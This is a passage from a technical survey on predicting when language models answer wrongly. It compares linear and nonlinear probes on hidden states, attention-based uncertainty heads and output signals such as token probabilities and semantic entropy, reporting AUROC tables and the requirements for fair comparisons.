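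Later studies mostly found the best layer between the middle and the end. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues saw poor results in early layers and little improvement after about the midpoint. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tested three Qwen3 models on trivia, maths and medical questions. The median best layer for probes that read the state after the answer was 19 of 28 for the 0.6B model, 25 of 36 for the 8B model and 57 of 64 for the 32B model. These layers are all 7 to 11 layers from the end, which suggests that distance from the last layer is a steadier guide than relative depth. That distance still varied a lot between datasets, from a median of 3 layers for medical questions to 15 for trivia.

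The last layer is often a poor choice because the model uses it to predict the next token. After "The canal opened in 1859", the next token may be a full stop, whose probability has little to do with whether the year is right. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. The probes worked best in late layers for short answers, but for full sentences they more often worked best in intermediate layers. The paper attributes this difference to next-token prediction.

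### Which token to read

A language model's hidden state at a token depends on that token and the ones before it. The state at the end of the question can reflect how hard the question is, but not which answer the model will write. The state at the end of a long response may mostly reflect what the model wrote last.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues tested probes at each of these places and at the *exact answer tokens*, the part of the response that determines whether it is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

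Orgad and colleagues used four models (Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each with and without instruction tuning) and ten datasets, including trivia, maths, common-sense reasoning and film reviews. The models could answer at any length and always generated the most probable next token. For most datasets, the researchers labelled each response right or wrong using a rule that compared it with the reference answer. They removed refusals, which would have been easy to classify as failures. They then fitted a linear probe for each token position and chose its layer using a validation set.

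The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned models. Winobias tests whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to when gender stereotypes may mislead it. The last row uses the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens instead of a probe.

| Signal | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: maths | Llama: trivia | Llama: Winobias | Llama: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
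| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, second-to-last token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Probing the exact answer token worked best in all six columns, although for Llama on trivia it was only 0.02 better than probing the last token. In nearly all the models and datasets, Orgad and colleagues found that the signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and rose again near the end.

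Averaging the hidden states over the whole response avoids having to choose a token, but it dilutes the useful ones. If the exact answer is 2 tokens out of 40, it makes up only 5% of the average. Using only the exact answer's tokens requires finding them first, and Orgad and colleagues needed an instruction-tuned model to extract the answer from each response.

They also found that the token just after the exact answer worked about as well. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) probes the first token after the answer and, as a control, the third token of the question. The model has processed almost none of the question by then, so a probe that did well there would probably be relying on a quirk of the dataset.

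### What else the answer's hidden state predicts

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to predict each pattern from the hidden states of a single answer, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models.

| Pattern in 30 samples | AUROC |
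|---|---|
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Refusal in at least half | 0.85–0.88 |
| Right in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| The same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |

One answer's hidden states were thus enough to predict fairly well whether further samples would scatter, but repeated errors were much harder to recognize.

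In another test, the error probe chose among the 30 sampled answers. This improved accuracy overall, and by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions, such as those the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. Part of the gain for that group comes from how it is defined. The most common answer to each of these questions is wrong, so majority voting gets none of them right and almost any other way of choosing would do better.

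### Learning semantic entropy without correctness labels

A probe can also learn to predict the spread of the samples directly. Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy, which is high when sampled answers differ in meaning. Training requires questions but no reference answers:

1. Generate one answer to each question by choosing likely tokens, and save a hidden state.
2. Sample ten more answers and compute their semantic entropy.
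3. Label each question "high" or "low", using the threshold that keeps the values in each group closest to the group's average, as measured by squared distance.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts this label from the saved state.

Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question, or none if it reads the last token of the question. Kossen and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi-3 families. On short answers, the probes predicted the high and low labels with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95, and did only slightly worse when reading the question alone.

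Some of the highest AUROCs came from Llama-2-7B on biomedical questions, where even the early layers gave very high values. That dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers, so the probe could do well just by recognizing them. A test on trivia is more convincing. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated chance of high entropy also fell, although it had never trained on questions with passages.

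They then used the probes to predict wrong answers. On the kinds of questions used in training, these probes did about as well as probes trained on correctness labels, with average AUROC differences between −2.0 and +2.8 points depending on the model. On unfamiliar datasets, they did better by 2 to 11 points. The probes still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten fresh samples, and like semantic entropy, they miss errors that the model keeps repeating.

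### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so it can't learn a rule such as "the answer is wrong when exactly one of these two numbers is high". SAPLMA's neural network can, but it has about 270 times as many parameters, so it is more likely to overfit a small dataset.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler method than logistic regression. They took the average hidden state for right answers, μ_right, and for wrong answers, μ_wrong, and scored a new state h by its position along the line between them:

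w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score = (h − ½(μ_right + μ_wrong)) · w / ‖w‖

For example, if the averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), then w = (2, 0) and the midpoint is (1, 1). The state (1.5, 3) is 0.5 past the midpoint in the direction of w, on the "right" side. The method needs no optimization, but it ignores correlations between the numbers in the state, which logistic regression can account for.

The linear probe also gave robust results with only 160 labelled trivia questions, and it worked as well with 2,560 as with the full set of 48,540. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues argue that a complicated, curved boundary between right and wrong answers would have required far more data. The results show that a linear direction captures a useful signal, though a nonlinear probe might find more. In a related comparison of classifiers whose input was an embedding of the question's text instead of hidden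 states, logistic regression beat boosted trees.

### Predicting failure before the answer exists

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on trivia questions, using only the hidden state at each question's last token. They also tested it on several other datasets, including questions about which country a city is in, simple sums, and GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems). For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on an OpenAI model's text embeddings of the same trivia questions. The table gives AUROCs.

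| Base model | Trivia: probe | Trivia: text | Cities: probe | Cities: text | Simple sums: probe | GSM8K: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.842 | 0.708 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.879 | 0.663 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
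| Mistral-7B | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.880 | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

On trivia, the text classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models, so much of the probe's success there could come from recognizing hard questions. The comparison slightly favours the text classifier, because it uses logistic regression, a stronger method than the probe's difference of averages. On cities, the probe did better for every model.

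Some of the probe's success comes from predicting refusals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and the questions the model answered this way had the lowest scores. Orgad and colleagues excluded such cases. A system that can already detect refusals gains little from predicting them, except the time saved by not generating them.

The trivia-trained probe worked on simple sums but was close to useless on GSM8K. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well on other GSM8K problems, which suggests that hidden states do contain some information about mathematical errors. When Kadavath and colleagues added arithmetic, code and word prediction to P(IK)'s trivia training, its AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752. Predicting failure before the model answers may still be harder for word problems, because a model that reasons step by step usually can't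 predict which answer it will reach, as Nakkiran and colleagues argued.

A question can also be risky because its text is damaged, for example by a bad scan or faulty speech transcription. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) tested five Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on text with words deleted, replaced or scrambled, or with irrelevant sentences inserted, at rates from 10% to 100%. A linear probe on the first layer's output at the last prompt token predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.78, and later layers added little.

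Flagging the riskiest 10% of inputs would catch 16% to 33% of all failures, and 58% to 77% of the flagged inputs would be real failures. The predictor probably succeeds partly by detecting how badly the text is damaged, since Garg and Beck pooled all the corruption rates. In a separate experiment, they trained probes within a single rate to rule out that explanation. A damage detector is still useful for an application that only has to decide when to ask for a cleaner copy.

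### Changing what the probe reads

A frozen model's hidden states serve to predict the next token, so a linear probe may not easily extract information about errors from them. One remedy is to change the states slightly. Mrykhin and Malykh insert a few trainable vectors among the model's input embeddings, where they act like extra words, and train them together with a linear probe while the model's own weights stay fixed. With five inserted vectors and 4,096-dimensional states, the predictor has 5 · 4,096 + 4,097 = 24,577 trainable parameters.

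Training used between 6,473 and 10,000 labelled answers per dataset. The inserted vectors reliably outperformed an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, raising AUROC by 0.027 to 0.113. For Qwen3-8B on trivia, AUROC rose from 0.762 to 0.856. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B on medical questions, where both methods were close to chance.

This method takes more computation. Every training step has to run through the whole language model. Training took about 85 minutes on one H200 GPU for Qwen3-8B on trivia and 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K. In use, the vectors change the hidden states of all later tokens, so a system has to run the question and answer through the model again instead of reusing the states from writing the answer.

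### Fine-tuning a model to judge answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, changed the model more extensively. They compared three predictors:

- A small neural network that reads the frozen model's last layer.
- The same network with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add small trainable corrections to the model's weights.
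- A model with LoRA that reads a question, an answer and a prompt asking whether the answer is correct. The probability it gives to "yes" is the confidence score.

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, up to a scaling factor, and trains only the thin matrices B and A. Kapoor and colleagues used a rank of 8. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B and A have 65,536 trainable numbers (2 · 8 · 4,096), compared with 16.8 million in W. An extra loss term kept the adapted model's text predictions close to the original's. Averaged over six models, the method reduced ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% and raised AUROC from 70.2% to 71.6%.

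The predictors were trained on about 20,000 answers from Llama-2 and Mistral models and tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. When the questions came with answer options, the frozen-model network was enough to beat the simple baselines. When the models had to write their own answers, only training through the model worked well, and the version with the prompt did best. About 1,000 labelled answers were enough to beat the baselines and were almost as useful as 20,000. Each training run took about one to three GPU-days, spread over four GPUs.

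The advantage over an ordinary probe may be smaller than this comparison suggests, because Kapoor and colleagues' frozen-model network read the last layer. When Azaria and Mitchell tested five layers on topics left out of training, the last layer did worst in both models. Mrykhin and Malykh's comparison is fairer in this respect because they chose the linear probe's layer on a validation set, and they still found a clear benefit from changing the hidden states.

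Kapoor and colleagues also tested how much their predictor relied on the answer. They replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the original correctness labels, so that only the questions were informative. This predictor was about as good as the frozen-model network but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to judge answers as well as to recognize hard questions. A different model could also judge the answers, and Mistral-7B predicted Llama-2-7B's errors better than Llama-2-7B did.

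GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the written answers. In a check on five subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from human graders' by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4 and 16.8 for a rule that searched for the reference text. These differences understate the labelling errors because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancel out in the accuracy estimate.

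### Uncertainty heads that read attention

A language model also computes attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Each layer has several *attention heads*, each with its own weights. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a few heads gave the previous token more weight when the answer was correct. Averaging over all heads mostly hid this difference, so a predictor has to learn which heads to use.

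*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva et al., 2025) trains a failure predictor called an *uncertainty head*, a small transformer that runs alongside the frozen base model. For each token, it takes as input every attention head's weights on the previous few tokens, usually two to five, and the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Mistral-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so the input includes 2,048 to 5,120 attention weights per token. The uncertainty head combines information across the response to estimate whether a particular claim in it is false.

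To produce the training data, the base model wrote biographies in response to up to 3,300 prompts. GPT-4o split each text into claims and labelled them, which cost about $100 per base model. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting false claims by Mistral-7B. SAPLMA and the uncertainty head were both trained only on biographies.

| Test topic | Random order | SAPLMA | Uncertainty head |
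|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The uncertainty head did better on every topic except landmarks. Adding training data from the other topics changed its results by at most 0.02.

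The improvement seems to come as much from the inputs as from the larger network. On a validation set of biographies, the same kind of head scored 64.2% with attention and token probabilities but 58.2% with hidden states. Adding hidden states to the other two inputs lowered the score from 64.2% to 58.9%. Shelmanov and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because hidden states contain a lot of information about the subject of the text. The input size may also have contributed. If they joined the states of all 32 layers, as their formula suggests, the hidden-state input had 131,072 numbers per token, compared with 4,096 for an ordinary probe on a single layer.

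## Do hidden states predict failures better than outputs do?

Shelmanov and colleagues' results suggest that extra information can make a predictor worse, because the predictor has to learn how to use it from a limited number of labelled answers. Whether hidden states predict failures better than outputs therefore depends on both how much information about errors each contains and how much of it a small classifier can extract.

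### The argument from information

A language model computes its next-token probabilities p from the last layer's hidden state h:

p = softmax(W · n(h))

Here n is a normalisation step and W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose g is the best possible rule for predicting errors from p. It also works from the hidden state, as g(softmax(W · n(h))), so the best predictor that reads h is at least as good as the best one that reads p at the same position.

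One can also normally recover n(h) from the full set of output probabilities. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, has a hidden state of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens (Kazei, 2026, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*), so the probabilities give far more equations than unknowns. The last layer therefore has little advantage over the full distribution. It has more of an advantage over what people usually keep from that distribution, such as the chosen token's probability, the entropy or an API's 20 most likely tokens. Earlier layers may also contain information that later layers discard.

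The text contains at least as much information as the hidden states, because a model with fixed weights always computes the same states from the same text. An ideal text classifier could therefore compute every hidden state from the text. But a classifier trained on a few thousand labelled answers can't learn to imitate an 8-billion-parameter model. Hidden states are useful because they contain the results of computation that a small classifier couldn't learn to do.

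Repeated samples are useful for a similar reason. The question and the model's weights determine how often each answer would come up, but a linear probe may not recover those frequencies from a single hidden state, especially if the model reasons at length before it answers. Sampling ten answers estimates the frequencies directly.

A probe may also have too few labels to learn from. Regularisation limits the resulting overfitting, but it can suppress a genuine weak signal.

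### Conditional gain

Many probing papers report a probe's AUROC either alone or next to the AUROC of one output signal. These figures don't show whether someone who already uses the outputs would benefit from also reading hidden states.

How much a probe adds to a token-probability score depends on the correlation between them as well as their separate AUROCs. Suppose each has an AUROC of 0.80, and both follow bell curves of equal spread for right and wrong answers. If the two scores are uncorrelated among right answers and among wrong ones, the best combination has an AUROC of 0.88, a gain of 0.08. If their correlation within each group is 0.9, the best combination has an AUROC of about 0.81, a gain of less than 0.01.

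The *conditional gain* measures this added value. If S is a predictor that uses the output signals and S + H is the same predictor with hidden states added, then

conditional gain = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

The definition comes from *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026), which counts the question text among the output signals. The gain depends on how good S is, so it is not a fixed property of the hidden states.

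### Measuring the gain against a combined baseline

Li and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the models answered multiple-choice questions. In the other, they read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to recall its identifier in a public catalogue, such as "CWE-79". The researchers marked a recall answer wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, but they accepted a real identifier for a different weakness, so this task measures fabrication rather than accuracy.

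Their baseline combined five groups of features:

- the answer itself (the chosen letter or the identifier)
- its surface form, such as length
- its text
- token probabilities and agreement among six responses, plus stated confidence on the recall task
- the text of the prompt

A logistic regression turned each of the five groups into one score, and a second logistic regression combined the scores. To measure the gain from the hidden state, the researchers added a sixth score from a probe on it and refitted only the second regression. The probe read a layer 70% of the way through the model, chosen in advance, either at the answer letter or averaged over the identifier's tokens. All answers to the same prompt stayed in one fold.

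| Model and task | Answers (wrong) | Baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiple choice | 1,750 (318) | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 1,746 (328) | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 1,746 (328) | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.039 (0.026 to 0.052) |
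| Qwen, recall | 8,664 (693) | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Llama, recall | 8,810 (339) | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) |

The hidden states helped in every row. On their own, they predicted failures much better on recall than on multiple choice, but they added far less to the recall baseline because it was already close to perfect. Qwen's recall baseline, for example, was only 0.011 below a perfect score.

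The baseline did so well on recall because the same identifiers appeared in training and test answers. A classifier that saw only Qwen's identifiers had an AUROC of 0.983, probably because it learned which of them were made up. Li and colleagues also divided the identifiers into five blocks and tested on one block at a time. Qwen's baseline then fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.029, with an interval of 0.014 to 0.043. The labels now depended only on identifiers in the tested block, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable.

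In relative terms, adding hidden states helped about equally on recall and multiple choice. On recall, it reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs (one minus the AUROC) by 14% for both models. On multiple choice, with the full response in the baseline, it reduced that share by 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama.

Llama's gain on multiple-choice questions depended partly on the baseline, which originally included the text of the chosen option but not the explanation. Llama typically wrote an explanation of nearly 900 characters, while Qwen usually replied with a single letter. Adding the full response to the baseline cut Llama's gain from 0.060 to 0.039, but Qwen's only from 0.029 to 0.028.

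Removing signals from the baseline increases the gain. Without token probabilities and agreement among samples, the AUROC of Qwen's multiple-choice baseline dropped to 0.568 and the gain rose to 0.257, even though the combined predictor's AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.825. A large gain can therefore simply mean that the baseline was bad.

On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, token probabilities and agreement alone reached 0.826, slightly more than the full baseline of all five groups, so the gain over the best single group is 0.023. Li and colleagues also left semantic entropy out of the baseline and represented text by word and character frequencies. A better text classifier would probably reduce the gains further, though a better probe could increase them. The alternative probes they tried on the same answers did worse than logistic regression. Boosted trees gave a gain of 0.023, and a neural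 network like SAPLMA's gave 0.005, with an interval that included zero.

Llama got 81% of the multiple-choice questions right. At that accuracy, the AUGRC formula shows that the 0.039 gain in AUROC, from 0.769 to 0.808, lowers the average rate of silent failures over all thresholds from 5.3% to 4.7%, or about six fewer undetected errors per 1,000 questions. A perfect ranking would lower the rate to 1.8%.

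### Smaller studies and weaker baselines

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, measured a conditional gain on a related problem. They wrote physics questions in families of four that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. A family counted as "sensitive" if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, which means its probability fell by about 40% or more. This label indicates unstable confidence, not a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered all four versions correctly in one sensitive family.

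The test had 135 families, 70 of them sensitive. Adding hidden states to nine other features raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 with an interval of −0.001 to 0.137. The nine-feature baseline again did worse than a classifier trained on just one of its features, next-token entropy, which reached 0.727. The improvement over the best output signal was therefore 0.045.

Mishra and colleagues also showed that a probe's advantage depends heavily on what it is compared with. Their probe alone had an AUROC of 0.760, which was 0.16 higher than a classifier on the model's written reasoning and 0.11 higher than one on the words of the prompt, but only 0.033 higher than the entropy classifier, with an interval of −0.074 to 0.141. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of stable families, the entropy classifier missed 64% of the sensitive ones, while the combination with hidden states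 missed 71%.

A comparison on code gave similar results. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hidden states of diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several rounds, can be used to predict whether a program will pass its tests. They compared only attempts at the same problem. For DiffuCoder-7B, the hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for token entropy and 0.798 for a confidence score computed with the response masked. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary model that writes one token at a time, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, lower than the 0.703 for the program's log-probability.

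These scores are for each predictor used alone, so they don't show whether a combination would do better. The DiffuCoder test is very small, with 95 attempts at 19 problems, and Miglani and colleagues advise against relying on their intervals because of a flaw in the resampling. Still, the results give no sign that hidden states predict failures much better than a good confidence score does.

Kazei compared probes with classifiers based on the question text, not with output signals. The probe read the last token of the question, before the model answered, while the baseline classifiers used the question's words, length, topic and similar features. On 784 questions written for the study, the probe predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would be right only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline, a difference within the noise. Its margin was larger for telling refusals from wrong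 answers, at 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B.

On PopQA, a set of factual questions, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B. Kazei points out that Llama 3's post-training included a step that taught the model to refuse questions it tended to get wrong. This may have made its hidden states more informative about its knowledge, but no experiment tested that explanation. A probe's value can therefore vary greatly between models of similar size, although an output-based predictor might also have captured much of Llama's 24.9-point gain.

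### Question difficulty

A probe can score well just by recognising hard questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of each. A probe that can only tell easy questions from hard ones would have an AUROC of 0.74. It could help decide which questions to send to a person, but so could any text classifier that recognised the same questions. The probe couldn't help choose between two answers to the same question.

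Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that question difficulty can account for much of an apparently large gain from using hidden states. Kirin tested a probe on synthetic logic questions with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin used only responses that had not stated an answer by then. The table compares the probe with baselines on this task and on GSM8K, where it read 96 tokens.

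| Questions | Test answers (wrong) | Baseline features | Baseline | With hidden states | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, original set | 412 (45) | Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Logic, harder set | 735 (59) | Token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Logic, harder set | 735 (59) | Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
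| GSM8K | 1,907 (85) | Token probabilities and problem features | 0.620 | 0.678 | 0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) |

The question features included prompt length and the number of steps in the proof. Adding them cut the gain on the harder set from 0.153 to 0.053, and the interval then included zero. Whether it included zero depended on how ties were broken when assigning questions to folds. When Kirin repeated the analysis with 31 random ways of breaking ties, the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

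The drop from 0.153 to 0.053 doesn't measure exactly how much of the signal was difficulty, because part of the drop comes from a change in how the features were compressed. In the first two rows, Kirin had compressed the hidden states and the output features together before fitting the predictor. The hidden states supplied 24,576 numbers and the outputs only a handful, so the outputs got almost no weight and the "combined" predictor was in effect just the probe. The later analyses compressed only the hidden states.

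Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. Among 73 such pairs from the harder set, the probe gave the right answer the higher score 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), while the baseline did so 52% of the time. So the probe detected something besides difficulty, although a word-frequency classifier on the same 48 tokens did equally well. The corresponding tests on GSM8K and on a second version of the model were inconclusive.

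The early signal also stopped helping once other answers were available. Kirin built a stronger baseline from the question features and the agreement, length and token probabilities of four finished answers to each question. Adding the early probe changed the AURC on the harder set by −0.0004, with an interval of −0.0014 to 0.0005. In Li and colleagues' experiment, hidden states still helped when the baseline included agreement among six responses. Their probe used hidden states from the answer itself, where Orgad and colleagues also found the strongest signal, while Kirin's used only those from the beginning of the reasoning.

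### Leaked answers and borrowed text

In *PARALLAX*, the largest comparison of detection methods, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compare 22 methods across 12 open-weight models and six datasets. They report that four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a legal one) put both a correct and a false answer in the model's prompt. A probe could then succeed by comparing the two answers, without detecting anything about what the model knows.

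To measure this problem, they used word frequencies to compute how similar the false answer was to the reference answer, without using a language model. This text-similarity control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They concluded that if a method's AUROC is close to the control's on the same dataset, the result isn't evidence that the method detects anything beyond wording.

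The control has its own weakness because it uses the reference answer, and ROUGE-L and similar rules assign the labels by comparing answers with that same reference. A high control score therefore doesn't prove that a probe exploited the wording. A re-run on HaluEval is better evidence. DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe trained on the differences between four upper layers, dropped from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

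They treat the other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as free of leaked answers. HaluBench contains questions from several fields. RAGTruth contains responses based on supplied documents, and experts checked the responses for unsupported statements. The table gives AUROCs for selected methods on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | HaluEval | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
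| SAPLMA, as a logistic regression on one layer | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Trained classifier on token log-probabilities | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.77 | not applicable |

On HaluBench, the two supervised probes each averaged 0.88, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT, and their lead held across all 12 models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the two probes as the consistent exceptions among methods that mostly failed, though a few other methods that use hidden states also reached 0.80 or more on HaluBench.

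Some of the probes' lead comes from training on labelled answers, which SelfCheckGPT, P(True) and the average log-probability did not use. A classifier trained on simple statistics of the token log-probabilities reached 0.76, compared with 0.56 for their plain average. The fairer comparison on HaluBench is therefore 0.91 for the probes against 0.76 for this classifier, which still favours hidden states. The text-similarity control scored 0.77, so wording is relevant on this dataset too.

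Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth and that none was significantly better than chance. But their full results include two scores outside that range, 0.78 for a method based on how much the hidden states vary between samples and 0.39 for another probe. They don't discuss the 0.78, so it may be an error or a promising result that they overlooked.

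The bigger problem is that the models apparently read stored answers that other systems had written, since each dataset has one set of labels for all 12 models. If so, the experiment tests whether a model's hidden states help it judge another system's text. It can't settle whether they predict the model's own errors better than its outputs do. It also puts SelfCheckGPT and similar methods at a disadvantage, because the token probabilities and samples of the model reading an answer don't measure the uncertainty of the system that wrote it.

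The near-chance results on RAGTruth are also limited evidence against hidden states. The labels concern whether a response is faithful to its documents, so a true statement can count as an error if the documents don't support it. DRIFT also had to fit 49,164 weights using only about 400 of the 500 responses. A probe with more data, or one trained on errors the model made itself, might have done better.

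### What a fair comparison needs

The flaws in these studies point to several requirements:

- **The base model's own answers.** The model should write the answers, and the correct answer should not appear in its prompt.
- **A trained baseline.** The output signals need a classifier fitted to the same labels as the probe. The baseline should also include the question and the full response, and it should do at least as well as its best single ingredient.
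- **A balanced way to combine signals.** Joining thousands of hidden-state numbers directly to a few output features can drown out the outputs. Li and colleagues avoided this by reducing each group to one score first.
- **A test within questions.** Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question shows whether the probe detects more than difficulty.
- **A layer chosen without the test data.** Mishra and colleagues and Miglani and colleagues both reported the best layer on the answers they used for scoring, which favours the probe.
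- **Enough errors.** With 318 errors, Li and colleagues measured Qwen's gain to within about 0.01. Kirin's 59 errors on the harder logic questions gave a margin of about 0.06, and the 85 errors on GSM8K gave about 0.10. A gain of 0.03 would be invisible in either of Kirin's tests.

Another control is to train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights, to check that the signal comes from what the model has learned. Reports should also give the AUROC of the baseline, the probe and the two combined, not just the gain, because a weak baseline can inflate the gain.

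### When each source of information is better

Outputs are the better choice when there are few or no labels, because agreement and semantic entropy need no labels for ranking. They are also better when the error is visible in the answer itself, as with made-up identifiers. For commercial models, they are often the only choice.

Hidden states are most useful to someone who runs an open-weight model, has a thousand or more labelled answers and lacks the compute for repeated samples. A probe that reads them can match or beat output signals that take several times as much computation. On multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues' probe read the hidden state of a single answer and scored 0.829 for Qwen, while token probabilities combined with agreement among six responses scored 0.826. For Llama, the probe scored 0.792, higher than even the fuller combined baseline, which scored 0.769.

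Combining hidden states with outputs usually predicts failures best, but the improvement over well-used outputs alone is modest. The most reliable estimates are the multiple-choice gains of about 0.03 for Qwen and 0.04 for Llama. These come from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, tested on questions in a single field. The gains could be different for larger models, or for the answers in which a model is most confident. Li and colleagues planned to measure the gain separately at each level of confidence, but abandoned that analysis because of a numerical fault in the token probabilities.

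## Can a predictor catch errors the model makes with confidence?

Output signals can catch a wrong answer only if its token probabilities are low or the model's samples disagree. A *confident error* is a wrong answer with neither sign, so a system that relies on output signals will miss it. The most studied kind is the *self-consistent error*, in which the model gives a wrong answer with the same meaning in every sample.

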